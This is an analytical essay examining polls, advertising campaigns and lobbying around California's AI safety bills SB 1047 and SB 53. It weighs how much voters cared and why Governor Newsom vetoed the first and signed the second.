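The California Chamber of Commerce, which had tried in 2024 to show that voters opposed SB 1047, bought advertisements in 2025 instead. On 25 August, five weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, it launched "Keep California Leading the AI Race", a campaign of online advertisements, videos and displays in public places (CalChamber, 2025). The campaign was to run for several weeks while lawmakers finished their work for the year.

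The campaign argued that California leads the world in AI and that too many rules could send companies elsewhere, which was close to the arguments in the Chamber's poll a year before. The Chamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, warned against "uneven, only-in-California regulations". The announcement didn't cite a poll. It also didn't name SB 53, and the Legislature was considering other AI bills, so the campaign can't be treated as an attack on SB 53 alone.

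Barrera repeated the message at a Politico conference two days later. CalChamber's *Barrera* (2025) supports the message with figures from Encina Advisors, the consultancy whose analysis the Chamber had used against SB 1047. In 2023, one part of the state's AI sector employed about 111,000 people at an average wage of almost $216,000 and generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax. These figures are evidence of how much California could lose if the industry left, but not of whether a disclosure law would make any company leave.

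For the Chamber, advertising had an advantage over polling because a slogan about leading the AI race is much harder to prove wrong than specific statements about a bill. Wiener and reporters could check the statements in the Chamber's 2024 poll question against the text of SB 1047. But lawmakers can't learn what voters think from a slogan, and no published survey seems to have measured whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

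### Polls about overriding state laws

While California was working on SB 53, Congress was considering whether to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and campaigners on both sides turned to national polls.

TechNet, one of the trade groups lobbying against SB 53, had Morning Consult poll 2,065 registered voters on 3 and 4 June. TechNet's *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* gives the main result in its title and also reports that 69 percent believed a "patchwork" of state laws would entrench big AI developers and make it harder for small companies to compete. "Patchwork" is a loaded word, and TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) shows that voters were agreeing with a statement TechNet had written. The argument also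 fits SB 53 poorly, because TechNet itself complained that the bill exempted small developers.

The Senate dropped the ban in July. Encode AI took credit for rallying opposition with five open letters, which it said represented more than 150 organisations and 850 concerned parents. Unlike a poll, letters like these show that some people cared enough to sign their names.

The proposal returned in November, after SB 53 had become law. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* described a leaked draft of a presidential order that would direct federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quoted the order, possibly from that draft, as calling SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". Even industry polling found little support for acting by presidential order. In TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans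 (75%) Want a Single National AI Development* (2025), 49 percent of voters wanted Congress to make decisions on AI policy and only 17 percent wanted the president to.

Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters about a bill to stop states from regulating AI. Fifty-two percent said states should be allowed to make their own laws, while 35 percent said they shouldn't. A later question, closer to SB 53's subject, began with the argument that blocking state laws would make sense if Congress set a national standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies. Fifty-six percent still wanted states to be able to add their own rules, and 31 percent did not.

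This is one of the fairer poll questions on preemption, because respondents heard a serious version of the other side's case. But only 1,468 people answered it. The number of respondents fell steadily through the second half of the survey, probably because people gave up, and those who remained may have been unusually interested in the subject. They had also just answered several questions that presented preemption as a Republican plan.

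### The 2026 district polls

By May 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were negotiating a federal AI bill that could override state laws. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, organised a letter from more than 40 organisations urging Trahan to reject any such deal (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). The letter cited a news report that the talks covered laws in California and New York. But it also warned of the threat to state laws on deepfake pornography and children's safety online, which directly affect far more voters than SB 53 does.

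The same month, the group commissioned Public Policy Polling to survey voters in each member's district. In Obernolte's district, it questioned 866 people on 14 and 15 May, nine tenths of them by text message. Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) gives the full wording. Respondents were told that Congress was considering a bill by Obernolte that would "weaken or water down" California laws against the most serious dangers of AI, such as biological and chemical weapons and "massive loss to human life". Asked whether Congress should weaken these laws or keep them, 56 percent said keep them, 16 percent said weaken them and 29 percent weren't sure.

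The question has the faults of both sides' polls from 2024. Like SB 1047's sponsors, the Tech Oversight Project described the state's laws only by the dangers they address. SB 53 does aim to prevent mass casualties, but the question didn't mention that it does so mainly by making companies publish their plans and report incidents. Like the Chamber, the group described the proposal it opposed entirely in its opponents' terms. Respondents heard no argument for a single national standard and nothing about federal rules replacing the state's. Yet the group itself later wrote in *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) that the bill would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

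The claim that California's laws were at risk had more basis than the Chamber's "orders from state bureaucrats", because blocking those laws was under discussion. But the terms of the deal were not settled, and on 1 June the group was still asking Trahan to withdraw from the negotiations.

Fifty-six percent is a modest result for a question worded so one-sidedly. It does suggest that support for such laws extends beyond Democrats, since the district leans Republican and 55 percent of respondents had voted for Donald Trump in 2024. But nearly three in ten wouldn't say whether Congress should weaken laws described as protecting them from mass death, perhaps because some suspected that the question left something out.

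The press release made the findings sound stronger. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) described opposition as overwhelming and called the sample "likely voters". Public Policy Polling called it "likely primary voters", a smaller and usually more politically engaged group. The release also reported that 43 percent would be less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening California's laws on catastrophic risk, but the question was about a candidate who voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails".

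The firm polled 637 likely voters in Trahan's district on 19 and 20 May. Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan's Constituents Oppose Congresswoman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports stronger opposition there, as one would expect in a more Democratic district. The table compares the two districts.

| | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Against weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
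| Less likely to vote for a candidate who would weaken them | 43% | 58% |
| Against weakening chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to vote for a candidate who would weaken them | 53% | 66% |

In both districts, more people said they would punish a candidate over chatbots than over catastrophic risk. The gap was ten points in Obernolte's district, although opinion on the two policies was almost the same. A third issue, speeding up data centres without local consent, would have put off 56 percent. So even in polls designed to defend laws like SB 53, the catastrophic risks the law addresses were the issue least likely to change votes.

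### A similar package in Massachusetts

The closest thing to a poll on SB 53's contents was a survey of Massachusetts voters in the summer of 2026, almost a year after SB 53 was signed. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, sponsored the survey while Massachusetts lawmakers were considering their own rules for frontier models. Several of the proposals closely resembled SB 53's provisions. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) lists reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protecting employees who report dangers, updating safety plans every year and paying up to $1 million for each violation.

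MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reports that 75 percent of respondents supported the package and 13 percent opposed it. Support was high even though respondents judged a much fuller description than the single sentences about safety tests in many of the SB 1047 polls. Massachusetts is strongly Democratic, like California, so a similar package would probably have polled well in California too. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and by 2026 AI was far more prominent than when Newsom signed SB 53.

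Many people who took a side knew little about the technology. In the toplines from MassINC Polling Group (2026), 28 percent of respondents said they were not too familiar or not at all familiar with generative AI tools. Only about 12 percent took neither side on the package, so at least 16 percent had an opinion on how to regulate the most powerful AI models despite being largely unfamiliar with such tools.

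## How much voters cared

Most polls on SB 1047 measured whether people supported the bill, not how much they cared about it. The few questions that pollsters asked about this in 2024 suggest that many more Californians supported the bill than would have based their vote on it.

### Would the bill have changed votes?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about this most directly in its July 2024 survey. After the main question on the bill, it asked what politicians should do, and then whether a state legislator's support for SB 1047 would affect respondents' votes.

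| AIPI question, July 2024 | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose the bill? | 59% | 20% | 22% not sure |
| Should Newsom sign it or veto it? | 52% | 14% | 34% not sure |
| Should your legislators vote for or against it? | 47% | 15% | 38% not sure |
| If your legislator supported it, would you be more likely to vote for or against them? | 38% | 16% | 47% no difference |

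Between the first question and the last, the share on the bill's side fell by 21 points and the share against it by 4. If the same people were on each side throughout, about two thirds of supporters and four fifths of opponents said the bill could affect their vote. This is weak evidence that opponents cared more, because the toplines don't show how individuals answered.

Answers like those in the last row are weak evidence of how people will vote. Taken at face value, they are still good news for the bill's backers, since a legislator's support for it would have pleased more than twice as many voters as it annoyed.

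Respondents who said a bill would make them "more likely" to vote for a legislator would not necessarily change their vote. A loyal Democrat who was always going to vote for a Democratic legislator could truthfully give the same answer as someone who would switch parties over AI. The breakdown by party suggests that many respondents were closer to the loyal Democrat. Democrats reported the largest effect, with 47 percent more likely to vote for a legislator who backed the bill and 11 percent more likely to vote against. But *Californians and Their Government* (2024), an October survey by the non-partisan Public Policy Institute of California, found that over nine in ten Democratic likely voters already planned to vote for their party's US House candidate. Independents were more divided between the parties, so the bill could have changed more of their votes, but 56 percent of independents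 in AIPI's survey said it would make no difference.

The question also covered only one issue. In a real election, people weigh a candidate's position on AI, if they know it, against party, personality and other issues. AIPI's respondents had just answered twelve questions about SB 1047 and had read the warning about biological weapons twice, so they were probably thinking about AI far more than they would be when voting.

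Voters may say they favor candidates who would regulate AI even when other issues matter more to them. In the Latino Community Foundation's *On the Heels of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024), 8 in 10 Latino voters in California said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The foundation called AI "a critical issue for many voters". But when asked about the top issues facing the country, the same voters named the cost of living, housing, and jobs. The Morgan Hill Times' *Inflation a top priority among Latino voters* reported that 57 percent put the cost of living and inflation first. Few people would say they were less likely to vote for someone who wanted AI to be safe, so the 8 in 10 figure is weak evidence of what would decide their vote.

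The Tech Oversight Project's 2026 district polls have the same weakness, but they are more useful for comparing issues because their questions favor every issue in the same way.

### What Californians put first in 2024

A better test is to ask people what matters to them without mentioning AI. In June 2024, and again from 7 to 15 October, just after the veto, PPIC asked Californians to name the most important issue facing people in the state. In June, 36 percent of adults named the economy, including jobs and the cost of living, 19 percent named housing costs and 13 percent named homelessness. The October figures were almost the same, at 35, 18 and 12 percent.

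PPIC reported the answers in categories that included water and the state budget but not AI. Anyone who named AI was probably counted under "other", which made up 8 percent of likely voters' answers in PPIC's October tables. AI's share must have been much smaller, because "other" also covered subjects such as schools and health care. PPIC may have put a few people who feared losing their jobs to AI in the economy category.

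Latino voters in California gave similar answers to a different pollster two months before the 2024 election. UnidosUS (2024), a Latino civil rights organisation, found that their top five priorities were inflation, affordable housing, jobs and wages, immigration, and gun violence.

Many Californians had concerns about AI. PPIC's *Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (2024) reports that 52 percent had an unfavourable opinion of it, and a third of workers were concerned that they could lose their jobs or some of their hours to it. In David Binder Research's May poll, 86 percent called AI safety regulation an important priority for the state. But respondents in that poll could call AI important without ranking it against other issues. When PPIC asked people to name a single issue, hardly anyone can have chosen AI.

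### Had voters heard of SB 1047?

The main polls on SB 1047 did little to measure how many people knew about it. In July, AIPI asked 15 questions, but none about whether respondents had already heard of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's pollster asked how much people had heard about AI, but not about the bill. The share who answered "not sure" is a poor measure of awareness, since people readily give opinions on unfamiliar bills.

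Indirect evidence suggests that awareness of SB 1047 was low. The bill was competing for attention with a presidential election, ten statewide ballot measures and the session's other bills, about 1,000 of which Newsom signed. Even the ballot measures, which voters would decide themselves, drew uneven interest. *Californians and Their Government* (Baldassare, Bonner and colleagues, 2024), a PPIC survey conducted from 29 August to 9 September, found that 26 percent of likely voters were most interested in Proposition 36, while far fewer chose any one of the other nine.

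The same survey included a question that would have been very useful for SB 1047. For several ballot measures, PPIC asked likely voters how they would vote and then how important the outcome was to them:

| Ballot measure, September 2024 | Would vote yes | Outcome "very important" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 36: theft and drug crimes | 71% | 41% |
| Proposition 3: right to marriage | 68% | 37% |
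| Proposition 4: climate and water bond | 65% | 32% |
| Proposition 2: school buildings bond | 54% | 19% |

A majority wanted the school bond, but fewer than one in five likely voters thought the outcome very important. On Proposition 36, PPIC found that 51 percent of those voting yes called the outcome very important, compared with 16 percent of those voting no, so the larger side also cared more. A similar pair of questions about SB 1047 would have shown whether the majority who supported it cared as much.

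PPIC's surveys from before and after the veto also allow a rough check on whether voters punished Newsom for it. Among adults, disapproval of Newsom rose from 48 to 53 percent between September and October. But disapproval of the Legislature, which had passed the bill, rose from 50 to 56 percent. If anger about the veto had driven the change, disapproval of the Legislature should not have risen too. Growing dissatisfaction with state government in general fits the numbers better, though the veto could still have had a small effect.

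### Concern about AI has grown more than its priority

By 2026 more people were worried about AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad 2026) reported that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year on a recurring Gallup survey question. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 56 percent of likely voters nationally were more concerned than excited about AI, while 18 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned was 41 percent among those under 35 and 73 percent among those 65 and over, who also tend to vote more reliably.

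AIPI also found that 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, though people can expect that without caring much about AI themselves.

Whether AI ranked high among voters' concerns in autumn 2026 depends heavily on which question pollsters asked. The figures from AP-NORC (a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago), Quinnipiac University's figures and Gallup's figures on data centres come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The first row comes from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which tracks answers to a question Gallup asks every month.

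| What people were asked | Result for AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September: name the country's most important problem | No more than 1% for advances in computers and technology | Economic problems, 31% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October: is this among the most important issues in your vote? | 35% | The economy, 85%; health care, 69%; the Iran war, 64% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October: is this extremely important to your vote for Congress? | 30% for the construction of data centres | The situation in Iran, 47% |
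| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September: are AI guardrails important? | 91% | None |

These poll results are compatible. 91 percent of respondents think AI needs guardrails, about a third count AI among the issues that matter to their vote, and 1 percent think of it first when asked about the country's problems.

Open-ended questions produce lower figures for every issue, so part of the drop comes from the format. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, 29 percent gave an economic answer. The economy's figure was almost two thirds lower on the open-ended question, but it was still a common answer, while almost no one named AI.

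Gallup's figure may understate AI's role in people's worries, because someone worried about automation or electricity prices might answer "unemployment" or "the cost of living". But Gallup asks the question repeatedly, and the technology category stayed at or below 1 percent every month from March to September 2026, so there is no sign that AI climbed the list of national problems.

AP-NORC's results are harder to compare over time. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name up to five problems the government should work on in the coming year. The most common answers were economic issues, immigration, personal finances and health care. People had to think of these problems themselves, but the October 2026 question named AI, so the 35 percent can't be read as a rise since December.

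Some of the growing worry is also about things other than the kind of AI that SB 1047 and SB 53 regulate. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A data centre affects people's surroundings, unlike a developer's safety protocol, and a voter who cares a great deal about one may have no view on the other. In the same poll, 86 percent favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But respondents were weighing safety against speed, so their answers don't show how much either mattered to them compared with the cost of living.

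### Evidence from the 2026 elections

Campaigners for regulation tried to show that AI could matter in close races. In January and February 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. Its *New Polling* (2026) reported that 81 percent of each group preferred guardrails, while 8 percent in the House districts and 6 percent in the Senate states preferred no regulation.

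Although the poll covered swing seats, its question measured only which side voters took, not how much they cared. An 81 percent majority can affect a race only if the candidates disagree, voters know it, and some voters care enough about the issue for it to outweigh others. If both candidates favour guardrails, even a voter who cares about nothing else has no reason to prefer one of them.

In July 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who wanted stricter rules therefore often had no obvious party to vote for, and would have had to learn individual candidates' positions.

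Voters also had other concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in October that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. In an AP-NORC poll that month, about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

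Democrats won control of Congress in November (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). The national result can't show whether AI changed any votes, because a party's gains also depend on other issues, the president's popularity and the quality of its candidates. A proper test would compare candidates who took opposite positions on AI in otherwise similar districts, and check whether they did better or worse than their party's overall performance predicted. Researchers could also run an experiment that shows voters invented candidates with randomly assigned positions on AI and other issues.

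Spending by AI political committees makes it harder to tell from election results whether voters cared about AI. If a committee opposed to regulation spends heavily against a candidate who then loses, the spending may have swayed voters who did not care about AI, especially if the advertisements were about something else. Finding out whether they cared would require knowing what the advertisements said and whether voters had learned the candidate's position on AI.

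Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be one of the most important issues for Americans in the 2026 midterms. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April 2026 which issues would matter most, and let them pick three. Of those surveyed, 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 9 percent chose crime, and 6 percent chose AI or data centres. The share choosing AI or data centres was similar among Democratic staff (7 percent) and Republican staff (5 percent).

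## What the record shows about the veto and the signing

If public opinion influenced Newsom's decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53, the record should show signs of it. Newsom might have mentioned voters or polls when explaining a decision, or Senator Wiener might have changed a bill in the direction the polls favoured. Newsom might have lost popularity after defying the majority. Opinion might also have changed between 2024 and 2025, which could help explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

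Politicians can read polls in private and rarely admit to following them, so their silence about polls proves little. Changes to the bills and the order of events are better evidence.

### What Newsom said

Newsom discussed SB 1047 on 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, at the company's Dreamforce conference. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reports that Newsom worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers. He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and added, "I can't solve for everything." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) also reports a commercial concern: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

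Newsom spoke openly about the lobbying. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes him backstage at the conference, listening to two AI leaders argue over whether he should sign the bill. He said that it had "created its own weather system", that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was", and that it had "divided so many folks". He probably meant the politicians, executives and researchers who were contacting him, since polls that gave voters both sides' arguments had found leads of about 40 points for the bill.

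Newsom (2024) gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it singled out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was being used in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing.

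The veto message mentions no polls and refers to the public only as people the state should protect. Newsom accepted the bill's aim, as most voters did, but rejected its way of reaching it. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that the state might need to act alone if Congress did not.

### How campaigners used the polls

Supporters cited polls at every stage. In June they told Playbook that the public was on their side, pointing to the 77 percent in David Binder Research's poll. The Future of Life Institute publicised a July poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) while the bill was in the Assembly, and in August AIPI used its next poll to argue against weakening the bill. Economic Security Project Action released its 80 percent figure on 18 September, the day after Newsom spoke at Dreamforce.

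AIPI also published its joint poll with Dean Ball while Newsom was deciding. The blogger thezvi writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the survey randomised the order of the two sides' arguments, a detail missing from AIPI's release. If so, the supporters did not benefit from always going last.

The California Chamber of Commerce got its poll into Politico's newsletter just before the Legislature's final votes, but other opponents relied on different arguments. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a separate national body, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Its letter cited a survey of small businesses, an estimate of AI's economic value and the concerns of two members of Congress, but no poll of voters. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) likewise cited opposition from politicians, business groups and AI experts. Most polls went against the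 opponents, so they had little reason to make public opinion their main argument.

Supporters don't appear to have won any concessions through the polls. The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which most voters in AIPI's latest poll had wanted to keep. In a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bustamante attributes the amendments to industry advice.

One of those concessions can be traced to an organised complaint. In June more than 140 founders of AI startups signed a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator. They argued that developers could go to jail because the bill required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener told Playbook that this was "completely and utterly untrue", but the August amendments removed the perjury penalty. Polls may have helped Wiener resist deeper cuts, but no published account of the amendments shows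 that they did.

### Calls, petitions and access

On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which listed "77% of California voters" in a "broad bipartisan coalition" with unions, researchers and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. But the 77 percent had only answered a survey question that didn't name the bill.

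The release also counts more than 4,000 supporters who called the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 who signed a petition organised by the campaign group Accountable Tech. These people knew about the bill and cared enough to act, which the polls could not show about their respondents. But 4,000 callers is about one for every 10,000 people in California, and the sponsors, who had an interest in a high count, did not say how many callers lived in the state. Opponents also had a petition, from the Chamber of Progress, but there is no published count of its signatures or of opponents' calls.

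Besides public opinion and phone calls, supporters had the backing of Hollywood actors, large unions and Elon Musk, who all wanted Newsom to sign. Wiener also held an online press event with the National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024).

Opponents of SB 1047 had closer ties to the governor than its supporters did. The American Prospect reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's, to press for a veto, and that Y Combinator had also hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. One of them, the investor Ron Conway, apparently lobbied against SB 1047, according to an Astral Codex Ten account that relies on anonymous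 supporters of the bill. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, but that total also covered dozens of other policies.

### Did the veto cost Newsom anything?

PPIC surveyed likely voters before and after both decisions, and the table shows how many approved of Newsom and of the Legislature.

| Survey | Approve of Newsom | Approve of the Legislature |
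|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 47% | 43% |
| September 2024, before the veto | 51% | 48% |
| October 2024, after the veto | 47% | 44% |
| February 2025 | 55% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 46% | 45% |
| October 2025, after the signing | 55% | 52% |

Newsom's approval fell four points after the veto, but the Legislature's fell by the same amount, so these figures again show no sign of a penalty for the veto itself. A fall of that size could also be chance, because each sample had about 1,100 likely voters, which gives a margin of error on the change of about 4 points even before weighting.

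The fall did not last, whatever caused it. Newsom's approval among all adults stayed below 50 percent throughout 2024 but was 52 percent by February 2025, according to PPIC's *Californians’ Changing Views of Their Governor* (2025).

The same table is only weak evidence that signing SB 53 made Newsom more popular. His approval rose nine points between June and October 2025, and the later survey began a week after he signed the bill. But the Legislature's approval also rose seven points, and much else happened in those four months.

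These surveys could not have detected a small group of angry voters. If all 4,000 callers had turned against Newsom, a sample of 1,100 people would probably not have included any of them.

Newsom may still have expected some disapproval. Ball suggested that Newsom had "probably" timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people would notice. Thezvi agreed, arguing that Newsom wanted to hide the veto of a popular bill. The evidence for this is thin. Newsom's deadline was the next day, and his office announced his plans for AI safety on the day of the veto (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

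### Why Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047

#### He thought it was a bad bill

Newsom's explanation for the veto deserves to be taken seriously, but parts of it are hard to accept. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a reply published by his office that the veto message criticised SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said the governor's office had not raised these points while there was still time to amend the bill. Thezvi pointed out that Newsom had worried in September about the effect on small developers, then objected that the bill left small models out.

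That objection is even harder to accept given that SB 53 also leaves out smaller models and applies its heavier duties only to the largest companies. If this had been a decisive flaw, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too, unless the working group had changed his mind.

Newsom's worry about a chilling effect fits both decisions better. SB 53 requires much less of developers, so they have less to fear from it. He may well have thought SB 1047 was badly designed, but probably more for the reasons he gave at Dreamforce than for the main one in his veto message.

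Investors seem to have been less worried about SB 1047 than Newsom was. On the day of his Dreamforce remarks, the bill's odds of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. Thezvi found no substantial movement in technology shares that day or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected the bill to do serious damage to companies such as Nvidia, the shares should have risen on those days. But share prices are weak evidence of how the bill would have affected startups and open-source developers, which were Newsom's stated concern.

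#### He was unsure and chose caution

Newsom may not have reached a firm view of SB 1047. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, said in KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry. He suggested that with so many companies calling it dangerous, "maybe the safer step is just vetoing".

If Kousser is right, lobbyists only had to make Newsom doubt that the bill was safe to sign, not convince him that it was bad. Polls could not settle that doubt, because voters knew even less than Newsom about how developers would react.

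#### He listened to organised opponents

Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blames wealthy donors and well-connected lobbyists. The record shows that such people had access to Newsom, but not what they said to him or whether it changed his decision.

Newsom did not always side with the industry. In the month before the veto, he signed more than a dozen other AI bills. That year he also signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of two technology trade groups. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times that the industry wished Newsom had decided differently on "plenty of issues."

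Newsom's vetoes of two driverless truck bills are a closer parallel to SB 1047. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles. At least 70 percent of voters in every group supported that bill, according to the Teamsters' *New Poll Shows Californians Overwhelmingly Side with Union Over Governor*. The Teamsters backed the bill, so their poll needs the same caution as the sponsored polls on SB 1047. Newsom vetoed a second version in 2024, and his veto message came out the day before the SB 1047 veto.

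The Teamsters are well organised but still lost twice, so organisation alone was not enough. Newsom seems to have put particular weight on keeping the technology industry strong. He may have done so because he believed in it, because the industry is important to the state budget, or because its leaders were his friends and donors. All three motives would lead to the same vetoes, so we can't tell them apart from the public record.

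#### He had little to fear from voters

Newsom never said he thought support for SB 1047 was weak. The bill's sponsors had tried to preempt that objection, and the summary of their May poll by David Binder Research stressed the "strong intensity of support". But respondents give up nothing by choosing "strongly support", and AIPI's July poll had found that almost half of voters would not judge a legislator differently for backing the bill. Even thezvi, who wanted Newsom to sign, called the objection that few voters cared much about the issue "still highly valid".

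Newsom was also in his final term, so Californians could not vote him out at the next election. KQED reported that some observers thought he was looking ahead to a presidential campaign and did not want to make enemies in the AI industry. The YouGov poll suggested that voters nationally also liked the bill, but a future candidate could expect donors to remember the decision longer than most voters would.

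This explanation is compatible with all the others, because the lack of a likely penalty would have left Newsom free to veto the bill, but he still needed a reason.

### Should a governor follow polls on a technical bill?

Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) presents the veto as a defeat for democracy by an industry pressure campaign. According to thezvi, Ball, by contrast, argued that voters' preferences should not determine whether a bill like SB 1047 is good.

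There is a good case for Ball's view. Voters can say how much they want protection from dangerous technology, but whether SB 1047 would have provided it depended on harder questions, such as whether computing power is a good guide to danger and how courts would interpret "reasonable care". Newsom had the full text, a staff and a month to decide, while poll respondents had only a paragraph about the bill. Support also varied so much with the wording that a governor who wanted to follow the polls would have had to choose among them.

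But this is an argument for using judgement, and the case for a veto was not clear. Prominent AI researchers were on both sides. Legislative staff had analysed the bill in detail, and both houses had passed it. A governor with wide discretion on technical bills can also more easily favour donors without voters noticing. The argument is also weaker against the broad finding that most people wanted some kind of safety law, which Newsom said he wanted too.

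### The Legislature agreed with the majority

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, so the "disconnect" Teri Olle complained of was between the public and the governor. This doesn't mean legislators were responding to the polls. The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, while David Binder Research was still conducting the first poll. By the Senate's final vote in August, supporters had published four favourable polls, yet the number of senators voting no had risen from one to nine. Opponents' lobbying over the summer is a more likely reason for the increase than public opinion.

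The Legislature also had little power to insist. California's legislators have not overridden a veto for more than four decades.

### What was different in 2025

Public opinion seems to have been about as favourable in 2025 as in 2024. The best evidence is the Carnegie Endowment's summer 2025 survey, which found strong support for mandatory safety tests and plans. If support was high in both years, its level cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but several other things had changed between the two decisions.

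| | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Safety duties, audits and limits on release | Disclosure |
| Governor's role before the decision | No input, according to Wiener | Set up the working group and helped refine the bill |
| AI companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave cautious support | Anthropic endorsed it; Meta welcomed the law; OpenAI sought a way around it |
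| Opposition campaign | Loud and public | Mostly in private |
| Newsom's view of federal action | Federal guidance was on its way | The federal government had failed to act |

Newsom's involvement may be the most important change. In 2024 Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with him while SB 1047 was moving through the Legislature. In 2025, in the governor's office's announcement, he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". SB 53 also followed advice Newsom had requested, and his staff had helped shape it before it reached him.

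The companies still wanted changes to SB 53, though it contained much less to object to than SB 1047. Transformer reported that in August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a similar European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Ball, a leading critic of SB 1047, put the chance of SB 53 becoming law by the end of September at about 75 percent.

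Transformer listed public opinion among Newsom's reasons to sign SB 53. Polls suggested that most of his Democratic voters did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and standing up to the industry might help him if he ran for president in 2028. But Newsom could have read similar polls in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, so public opinion can only have mattered in combination with something new, such as a bill that would lose him less support in the industry.

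The signing announcement cites no polls either. It says twice that the law will build "public trust", the closest either decision document comes to discussing public opinion. Newsom presents that trust as a benefit he expects from the law and does not claim to be doing what voters asked.

Newsom's other decisions in 2025 also suggest that the content of a bill mattered more to him than its popularity. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) describes two bills on companion chatbots. Newsom signed the milder one, which his office had helped shape. He vetoed the stricter one, which child-safety campaigners preferred and technology lobbyists had fought with a large social media campaign. But he also signed a law that makes it easier for people to stop companies from selling their data, over the objections of technology and advertising groups.

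Public opinion may have had a slower, indirect effect. Newsom announced the working group on the day of the veto, "perhaps anticipating criticism", as the Los Angeles Times put it. The group's report then became the basis for SB 53. If Newsom promised an alternative because he knew voters wanted AI regulated, public opinion helped produce the 2025 law even though it did not prevent the 2024 veto.

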